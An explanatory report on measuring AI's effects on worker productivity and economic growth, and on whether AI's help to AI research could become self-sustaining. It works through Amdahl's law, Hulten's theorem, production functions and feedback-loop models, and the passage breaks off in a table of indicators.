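For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in pay and hours between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and workers whose employers did not. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

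The Danish records are good evidence that chatbots hadn't yet changed pay or hours much. They are weaker evidence about output, because someone who saves an hour may do more work for the same pay in the same working week. The surveys also came before capable agents were widespread, so they don't cover the effects agents have had since.

### Checking a claim that "AI does X% of our work"

The same few questions apply to most claims of this kind. The table uses an invented company's claim that "AI does 70% of our engineering work" as an example.

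| Question | The company's answer | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of what? | Merged pull requests with an AI label | People may have written part of each one, and the figure leaves out design, meetings and customer support |
| Did the total change? | It rose from 1,000 a month to 2,000 | AI gets credit for 1,400, but at most 1,000 of those are additional work, because the total rose by only 1,000 |
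| Who checked the work? | People reviewed 90% before and 60% now | Unreviewed changes rose from 100 a month to 800 |
| What reached customers? | Releases rose from 20 a month to 22 | Releases rose by 10% while merged changes doubled |
| What else changed? | The company hired 10% more engineers | Releases per engineer did not rise |

The releases may have become larger or better, so the reader also needs to know whether customers use the product more or pay more for it. If the company can't say, it can support only the claim that AI gets credit for 70% of its merged changes.

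## Adding task gains up to total productivity

A company that can't measure its finished output may still be able to estimate its total productivity gain from the gains on single tasks, and economists do the same for whole countries. Simply averaging the task gains doesn't work, because AI may speed up tasks that take up little of the work week, while everything else takes as long as before.

### Amdahl's law

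The simplest rule takes its name from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who worked out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of time that the faster part used to take, and s is the speed-up on that part. Suppose a researcher codes for 20 hours of a 40-hour week, and AI makes her coding eight times as fast. Coding now takes 2.5 hours and everything else still takes 20, so the week's work takes 22.5 hours, a total speed-up of 1.78. Even if coding took no time at all, she would need 20 hours, so the total could never exceed 2. A modest gain on her other work would help more than any further gain in coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, the week's work would take about 18 hours, a total speed-up of 2.24.

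Amdahl's law gives the researcher's gain in output only if each finished project needs the same mix of coding and other work as before, so that she divides her spare 17.5 hours in the old proportions. Unlike a program, which has to run the same steps each time, she can change what she does, and she might do better by coding extra analyses that were never worth doing by hand. In METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and code changes, Amdahl's law gives the lowest of the three figures, the speed-up on her old tasks.

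### From tasks to an economy

For an economy, the usual rule is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Applied to tasks, it is:

total gain ≈ w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here w is a task's share of all costs and g is the proportion by which AI cuts the task's cost. If bookkeeping makes up 5% of all costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 1%. Cost shares can serve as weights because, in a well-functioning market, firms pay for each task roughly what it adds to the value of output.

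The theorem is exact only for small savings. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5% of firms' costs and AI cuts its price to a tenth. If firms buy as much bookkeeping as before, they save 90% of that 5%, or 4.5% of all costs. If they keep spending 5% of their costs on it, and so buy ten times as much, the gain is 0.05 × ln 10, or about 12%. The natural logarithm, ln, turns a speed-up into a gain that researchers can add across tasks. For a 20% saving, the two methods give almost the same answer.

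In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) used the theorem to argue that AI would have a small effect on growth. According to Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with tasks that account for 18% to 19% of all wages, but that only about one in four of those tasks would be worth doing with AI, given its cost. He assumed a saving of 27% on each, the average from the early experiments on professional writing and customer support. By Adhikari's account, the total productivity gain comes to 0.62% over ten years, or about 0.06 percentage points a year.

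In November 2025, Anthropic applied the same theorem to Claude's estimates of time saved in 100,000 conversations. It weighted each task by Claude's estimate of the share of working time the occupation spends on it, and by the occupation's share of US wages. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample counted as saving no time. Assuming that the whole economy adopts AI over ten years and the models don't improve, Anthropic calculated that labour productivity would rise by 1.8% a year, which is about as fast as US labour productivity has grown since 2019. Software developers accounted for 19% of the gain.

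Anthropic's estimate of 1.8, which it called an exercise and not a prediction, is 30 times Acemoglu's 0.06. The two estimates cover about the same share of wages, so the gap must come from other inputs. The table replaces Anthropic's inputs with Acemoglu's one at a time. The calculation is rough because it applies the average saving to every task.

| Step | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate | 1.8 |
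| Cut the time saved per task from 80% to 27% | 0.35 |
| Count only a quarter of the tasks as worth doing with AI | 0.09 |
| Report total factor productivity instead of labour productivity | 0.06 |

Total factor productivity is output for a given amount of labour and capital. It rises by less than labour productivity because part of the gain per worker comes from extra investment. Anthropic's figure for total factor productivity growth is 1.1% a year, which is the fairer one to compare with Acemoglu's.

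The time saved per task contributes most to the gap, and Adhikari attributes the whole gap to it, but Acemoglu's cost filter accounts for another factor of four. Anthropic needs no such filter for the conversations it observed, since people had evidently decided that Claude was worth using. But the 1.8% also covers every other instance of the same tasks, and it is less clear that all of those would be worth doing with AI. Anthropic's use of logarithms also roughly doubles its estimate. It counts a fivefold speed-up as ln 5, or 1.61, whereas the share of time saved is 0.80.

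Neither value for time saved is a good guide to late 2026. Acemoglu's comes from experiments with models from 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic's is probably too high, like other estimates based on transcripts. The true figure for current models probably lies between the two, but that range is so wide that the effect on growth could be barely visible or large.

### Counting failures and bottlenecks

In January 2026, Anthropic revised its estimate to account for failures, multiplying the gain on each task by the share of attempts that succeeded. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 based on Claude.ai conversations and 1.0 based on API traffic. Even 1.0 point a year, if it lasted ten years, would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

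This correction is mild. For college-level tasks, which have a twelvefold speed-up and a 66% success rate, Anthropic's method gives 0.66 × ln 12 = 1.64, equivalent to a speed-up of about 5. If users redid every failed task by hand, the speed-up would be about 2.4. Multiplying by the success rate makes sense if people learn which parts of a task Claude can do and use it only for those.

Anthropic also tested for bottlenecks. For example, teachers may plan lessons faster with AI but still spend as long in the classroom. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the whole job, and when it is above 1, workers can shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most. Anthropic applied σ to the tasks within each occupation, then used Hulten's theorem to add up the gains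 across occupations.

| σ between tasks in a job | Points a year, ignoring failures | Points a year, counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 | Not given |

The estimate depends even more on a less visible choice, the minimum number of conversations a task needs to be counted. The January sample had a million conversations, ten times as many as the November one, so it contained many more rare tasks. Anthropic set the minimum at 200 because that reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have raised the estimate to about 5 points. Some threshold is reasonable, since 15 conversations in a million are thin evidence that AI could speed up all such work in the country, but nothing in the data shows that 200 is the right one.

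### Eight times the code

The same problem arises on a smaller scale within a research team. In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic from the company's eightfold rise in merged code per person. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output across all their work, including meetings and thinking.

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. The most common is the Cobb-Douglas function:

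Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is the value of the research, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is 0.5, doubling the code alone multiplies the value by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, however much code the team already has. Increasing the code always raises the value, but by less than increasing code and everything else in the same proportion.

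Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and assumed that AI didn't help with the other half of the job. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83 times the output. The result depends heavily on β. It would be 1.87 if coding had taken 30% of researchers' time, and 4.29 if it had taken 70%.

A constant-elasticity function (CES for short) lets the measurer choose how well one kind of work makes up for the other:

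Y = [β·C^ρ + (1 − β)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

In this formula, C and N are multiples of their amounts before AI. When σ is 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is 0, a team needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs frames and wheels, and Amdahl's law gives the gain. Nobody has measured σ for AI research. The estimated total gain depends on σ if we know only how much faster people code, but hardly at all if we know how much code they produce.

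| σ | Uplift if coding is 8 times as fast | Uplift if code output is 8 times as high | Coding speed-up implied by that output | Share of time then spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |

The amount of code researchers produce is their coding speed multiplied by the time they spend coding. If other work is a severe bottleneck (σ = 0.5), they shift many hours from coding to that work, so they can produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding about 23 times as fast. If code replaces other work easily (σ = 2), they spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of only 4.8 times is enough. The uplift is almost the same in both cases because the speed-up is larger where extra code is less valuable.

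The match is close partly by luck, since the factor of 8 happens to be near 7.4, which Kwa shows is about the rise in code output at which the answer is least sensitive to the elasticity σ. At a factor of 4.4, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would give 2.23 and 1.97, still a narrow range.

When σ is 0, code output can at most double, because each project still needs as much other work as before. Kwa concludes that fixed proportions can't describe Anthropic. He also thinks its staff probably spend at least 17% of their time coding, which would put σ at 0.5 or above. Anthropic could settle this by measuring how its staff divide their time.

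### What could make 2.83 too high

This calculation treats a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written before AI. Kwa adjusts for AI code being wordier by dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, which reduces the rise to a factor of about 4.4 and the uplift to 4.4^0.5, or about 2.1.

AI probably also speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than code that a large training run depends on. Kwa built a second model in which the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. The two kinds are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. To see the effect, take a team that used to write 100 lines a day, half of them low-stakes:

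- To reach 800 lines, AI has to make low-stakes code about 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast.
- The team then writes about 590 low-stakes lines and 210 high-stakes lines.
- High-stakes code has risen only about fourfold and limits the value of the rest, so all the code together is worth about 6.2 times as much as before.
- The uplift is 6.2^0.5, or 2.49.

Kwa's results run from 2.33 to 2.66 as the low-stakes share of coding time before AI varies from 90% to 30%. If the code is also 1.83 times as wordy, the range falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

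Two of his other caveats are harder to quantify. Staff may write a lot of barely useful code, an example of what are known as Cadillac tasks in transcript studies. The model partly accounts for this, since extra code is worth less when other work is scarce, but people may write more of it than the model implies. They may also write code because it has become fun. The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, which is difficult if they misjudge how much AI helps them.

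The estimate could also be higher, rising from 2.83 to 3.22 if AI made the non-coding half of the job just 1.3 times as fast. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic an uplift above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

Kwa presents this as his opinion, notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did, and reports that colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa has concluded too much from a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy, with around half of it of very low value, which would leave closer to 2.5 times as much real code. That would be an uplift of 1.6 under the Cobb-Douglas formula. After Anthropic described Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave 1.55 as his best guess for the uplift, with low confidence.

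The lines of code therefore support an uplift of about 1.6 to 3. The uplift is in the upper half of that range only if AI-written lines are nearly as useful as the old ones, which the evidence from finished software makes doubtful.

### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

Making researchers faster speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. A researcher who can write eight experiments a day gains little if the company's chips can run only two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's poll, that research output rises by less than the uplift on human tasks because labour is only one input to research. It also says the poll's fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate.

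Greenblatt treats labour and computing power as the two inputs of a Cobb-Douglas function:

pace of algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

Algorithmic progress means finding better methods that get more capability from the same chips. Holding computing power constant isolates AI's contribution and makes the second term 1. An uplift of 2.83 then gives 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. A doubling requires an uplift of 2^(1 ÷ 0.55), or about 3.5. This helps explain how Kwa can estimate an uplift above 2 while Anthropic describes its AI-driven acceleration as well short of a doubling, since they are describing different quantities.

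Kwa compares the 3.5 figure with Anthropic's threshold of doubling the overall pace of its AI progress. But Greenblatt attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which AI labour doesn't speed up in this calculation. The research speed-up (the effect on the overall pace) is then ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓, or 1.5. Doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 5.3.

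Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice of exponent makes more difference than any of Kwa's adjustments for low-stakes code.

| Labour exponent | Algorithmic progress at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift that doubles algorithmic progress | Uplift that doubles overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 times | 10 | 21 |
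| 0.55 | 1.77 times | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 times | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Other forecasters make different assumptions. Greenblatt understands the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require an uplift of about 8 to double the overall pace. Anthropic has written that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, or about 40 if that uplift is the 4 from its poll. In Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.25, just outside his plausible range. Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its statement, so outsiders can't tell whether it believes computing power is a severe limit or the poll's 4 overstates the true uplift.

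Holding computing power constant shows what AI contributes, but not how fast research effort is growing. Kwa gives the example of a company whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Its effective research input would be 8^0.45 × 3.5^0.55, or about 5 times its old level, although AI labour would account for only a doubling. (Progress would rise by less if new ideas are getting harder to find.)

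### How much computing power limits research

People who expect weak limits argue that good researchers can save computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, designing them better, or testing ideas on a small model before trying them on a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a labour exponent of 0.7 for technological research in general, because about 70% of US spending on research and development goes on labour. AI companies need far more computing power than most laboratories, so 0.7 may be too high for them.

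Those who expect strong limits reply that researchers must eventually test an idea at full scale, and that more thinking cannot replace the test. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an extreme version of this view, in which algorithmic progress depends only on computing power for experiments and researcher uplift has no effect on its pace. The paper adopts this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the model simple, so the model illustrates the view but is not evidence for it.

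The main attempt to measure the limit, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), produced two opposite estimates. It used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies shifted heavily towards computing power in response, and one estimate put the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour at 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes.

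They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. The largest models had grown so much that an experiment near their size had become more expensive. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

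Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right.

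A low elasticity would limit the pace of algorithmic progress, however much labour AI supplies. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post, calculates this limit using a CES function that weights labour and computing power equally. For the range of elasticities that economists have estimated in other settings, the limit is between 2 and 100 times today's pace. The table applies the same function to two levels of researcher uplift, with computing power held constant.

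| σ between labour and computing power | Pace at an uplift of 2.83 | Pace at an uplift of 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 1.6 times | 3.9 times | About 6 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.7 times | 10 times | None |

At the levels of uplift that anyone now claims, the elasticity barely matters, and Greenblatt's simpler formula works nearly as well, though he trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. Every row of the table therefore fits the data from the companies' first years with AI agents about equally well, so those data can't show which ceiling applies. If AI systems could do nearly all the work of researchers, the elasticity would determine whether progress became two or ten times as fast.

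## When AI's help to AI research becomes self-sustaining

If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, the next model arrives sooner. With that model, research might become 1.6 times or three times as fast as it was without AI. The extra progress would soon fade in the first case but could build on itself in the second. A company would report the same speed-up of 1.5 today in either case.

Showing that AI progress is becoming self-sustaining requires three measurements that a count of delegated tasks doesn't provide. The first is how much research output rises when the AI improves, and the second is how much of that extra output reaches the next model. The third is how much progress came from hiring more people or buying more chips, which has to be subtracted.

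### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread widely on social media after Anthropic published figures on its engineers' output, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. A METR note finds that everyone uses the phrase for some kind of feedback in which what AI models can do affects how they improve. People disagree about how strong the feedback has to be.

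| Meaning | Who uses it, according to METR | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement | Karpathy, Patel, Musk and the web forum LessWrong | AI helps to build better AI |
| Feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth | Lambert | The percentage growth rate keeps rising because of the feedback |
| AI that develops its successor on its own | Favaro and Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* | People do no essential part of the work |

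Recursive self-improvement has already begun by the first meaning, but Favaro and Clark acknowledge that it hasn't by the third. Even one person may use two meanings. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) quotes Clark's distinction between a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound.

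*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions, from a model revising its own answer to AI systems doing AI research. Recursive self-improvement can happen without a program that rewrites its own code. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it can run through a whole organisation of people, agents, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

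In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" instead. They mean that AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human staff and training chips, stop growing.

Self-sustaining progress in AI research is different from full automation. Progress could accelerate while people still did some of the work. A company could also automate all its research and still see progress slow down, if new ideas became harder to find faster than its AI improved. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

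### The loop, link by link

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2 on one basic measure by a factor of 700.

The loop has three links:

1. Better AI makes research more effective, for example by writing experiment code with fewer faults.
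2. More effective research raises algorithmic efficiency faster.
3. Higher algorithmic efficiency lets a company train a better model on the same chips.

The second link tends to weaken over time because researchers find the easiest improvements first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

Experiments also need computing power, so a company's chips limit how many new ideas it can test. Adding researchers, whether human or AI, can lead to duplicated work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that doubling all the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, whereas two research teams may have the same idea, which is worth little the second time.

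### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that new staff produce one unit of AI progress, and that the better AI then leads to a further 0.3 units. Those 0.3 units lead to another 0.09, and so on:

1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 1.43

The feedback adds a total of 43% to the original progress before it fades out. If each unit of progress led to another 0.9 units, the total would be 10 times the original progress. If it led to 1 or more, each round would be at least as large as the one before, so total progress would have no limit.

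A company can delegate most of its work to AI and still have feedback of only 0.3. For example, if AI does 80% of the research tasks but every team has to wait for chips, a better model adds little to the research, because it finishes those tasks sooner and the teams then wait longer. Another company might delegate only 20% of its tasks and have much stronger feedback, if each new model takes over work that was holding up everything else.

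### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the three links. In simplified notation, acceleration is self-sustaining if:

r × e × c > 1

Each symbol is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%:

- **r, the return to research**, is how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It is lower if ideas quickly get harder to find. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments.
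- **e** is how much research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%.
- **c** is how much AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

The product r × e × c plays the same role as the 0.3 in the illustration.

The economists estimate r by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They assume that both tripled each year, which gives an r of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Treating each extra point on the index as the same proportional gain in capability, they estimate c at about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points.

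If r is 1 and c is 6.5, e has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

The economists then estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as its staff poll suggested, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. The economists conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

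At 9% per point, the product of the three links is about 0.6. The true value may be nearer 0.3, because the poll probably overstates the gain and research also depends on computing power. An uplift of 2 instead of 4 would halve the product, and giving labour the 0.55 exponent that Greenblatt uses would roughly halve it too. The poll was also about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so the 16 points only approximately match the gain.

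### How easily the result could change

METR describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft, partly because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table applies the same formula to four estimates the economists cite, assuming that research effort triples every year. Pretraining is the first main stage of training a model.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
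|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (pretraining; used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than the calibration assumes, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

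An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four points would be about 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, so their result doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

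The most uncertain link is e, the effect of better AI on research effort, for which they have "almost no evidence". Most productivity studies compare people with AI to people without it, but measuring e requires comparing how much research people complete with one model to how much others complete with a slightly better one.

Spending figures offer an indirect way to estimate e. If a company spends its money sensibly, the share of its research budget that goes on running AI researchers roughly indicates how much its research would gain from additional AI labour. Multiplying that share by the benefit of a smarter model over more copies of the old one gives e. Older studies put that benefit at 0.15 to 0.3. For e to reach the 0.15 threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget, and perhaps all of it, on running AI researchers. No company publishes the share, although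 OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it is rising quickly.

### The case for strong feedback

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research. A company now has to hire people to get more researchers, but after full automation it could run more AI researchers on its existing chips whenever its software became more efficient. If doubling the software's efficiency doubled the amount of AI labour, e × c would be 1, and the condition would depend only on r.

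Davidson defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is greater than 1, progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson compared past improvements in software with growth in the number of human researchers. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. They conclude that fully automated research could produce far more advanced AI within months, even on a fixed stock of chips.

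Ho and Whitfill object in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that counting only researchers leaves out the chips they used, which also multiplied over the period. According to a summary of their calculation, computing power accounts for two thirds of the research input, which cuts the return to labour about threefold, to below 1. More AI researchers would then speed up progress for a while, but the acceleration would fade without more chips.

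Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power and months-long training runs would slow progress. They reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a company could run more of them on the same chips. This is persuasive for experiments of a fixed size, but less so if researchers have to test their ideas on models close to the largest ones, because the largest models have grown too.

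Computing power can also grow. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes further loops in which AI designs better chips and helps to manufacture them. Cunningham and colleagues' model adds the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops together. A research loop of 0.6 would not be self-sustaining alone, but it would be if the economic loops contributed another 0.5. The economic loops are slower because factories and power stations take years to build.

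### The case for limits

Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research effort can't replace computing power and data for long. Computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software had both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends on experiments. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett argue that if the figure were similar in AI research, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

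Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, and Whitfill and Wu could not determine the figure from AI companies' data. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that their evidence is weak and that AI research could be an exception. Even under their assumption, up to about two years' worth of software progress could happen quickly before reaching the limit, since efficiency was only tripling or quadrupling each year.

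Some algorithms also need more computing power before they become useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, AI researchers could discover good methods that their company doesn't yet have enough chips to use. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. A company with a fixed supply would have a reason to look for methods that work with the chips it has.

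Data could be another limit. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as carefully filtered text and training exercises made by experts. Filtering old text may give only a one-time gain, but AI systems could help produce new exercises, so this limit might weaken as AI improves.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will soon be able to do a researcher's whole job. They judged that only 6 of 14 tasks listed for medical scientists need abstract reasoning alone, while the others require skills such as handling samples or running long projects. AI researchers don't handle samples, so the example probably overstates how hard their job is to automate. But they do need judgement to choose a promising direction, and AI may be improving at this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers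 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

An experiment by METR provides some direct evidence of diminishing returns to AI labour. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, and better agents may keep finding improvements for longer.

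AI might also improve only part of the process. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on each of two steps, and AI keeps making one of them more efficient. Even if that step eventually needed no computing power, the run would still need half as much as before. Progress would accelerate for a time and then stall, unless AI began to improve the other step too.

### A reproduction number for AI research

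Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for AI research:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is the gain in research productivity that a small improvement in AI could bring, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model after testing and training, and σ is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the result is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

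Suppose an improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 20%, but only half of that gain reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 15% harder. R, the ratio of the gain that reaches the next model to the added difficulty, is then 0.5 × 20 ÷ 15, or 0.67. If the developer improves its testing so that 90% of the gain reaches the next model, R rises to 1.2, although the AI is no more capable than before. This fraction can be high even when people review everything, if they do so efficiently, and it can be low in a fully autonomous process whose results keep failing their tests.

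Progress can be fast even when R is 1 or less. In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and chips speed up progress without changing R, because the company also reaches the harder problems sooner. Progress can also look slow at first when R is above 1. An extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle, so with R at 1.2 and two cycles a year, it would grow by no more than 44% a year. R may later fall below 1 as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

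Burtsev has no direct measurements of χ, a or σ, so his simulations only illustrate how the model behaves. In one simulation, R never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time to reach a distant capability target from 96 years to 74.

The number for a whole industry can also be higher than the number for any company in it. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two AI companies leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at its competitor, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. The number is 0.7 for each company measured alone and 1.1 for the two together.

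## Testing for recursive self-improvement with company records

AI companies hold most of the records that could show how strong the feedback loop in AI research is. But a fast-growing company always has some figures that are rising steeply and others that aren't, so anyone who picks an indicator after seeing the data can find evidence that the loop is strong or that it is weak. In a fair test, before seeing the data, researchers choose an indicator for each link in the loop and write down how it would change if AI were speeding up its own development. They then compare that forecast with the measured pace.

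### Writing the forecast first

| Part of the loop | Possible indicator | Forecast if feedback is getting stronger | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI makes research more effective | Trials that give staff either the old model or the new one | Each new model adds more to finished research than the last one did | The trial's tasks happen to suit AI |
| More effective research raises algorithmic efficiency | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | It falls by a larger percentage each year | The company hired more people or ran more experiments |
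| Higher efficiency gives better models | Scores of new models, allowing for the computing power used in training | Scores rise faster than computing power can explain | Developers trained the models for the benchmarks |
| Outside inputs | Numbers of staff and chips | They grow no faster than before | – |

The last row is a control, because if a company doubles its research staff and its models improve faster, the added staff may explain all of the speedup.

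The efficiency indicator in the second row can be misleading unless the best scores are measured too. Chan and colleagues point out that reaching 50% on a benchmark could become cheaper every year while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%.

A forecast also needs a number and a date, so that nobody can redefine the target later to fit the result. In August 2025, METR published a survey that asked whether the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Reaching that target would not prove that recursive self-improvement was the cause, however, because a rush to build data centres could also triple the growth rate.

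### What a company could record

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen indicators, six of which relate most directly to how much research a company has handed to AI and what the company gains from doing so.

| Indicator | Change that would suggest automation | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Researchers spend less time coding and more time directing AI and checking its work | The company, with time-tracking software | The software misses thinking done away from the screen |
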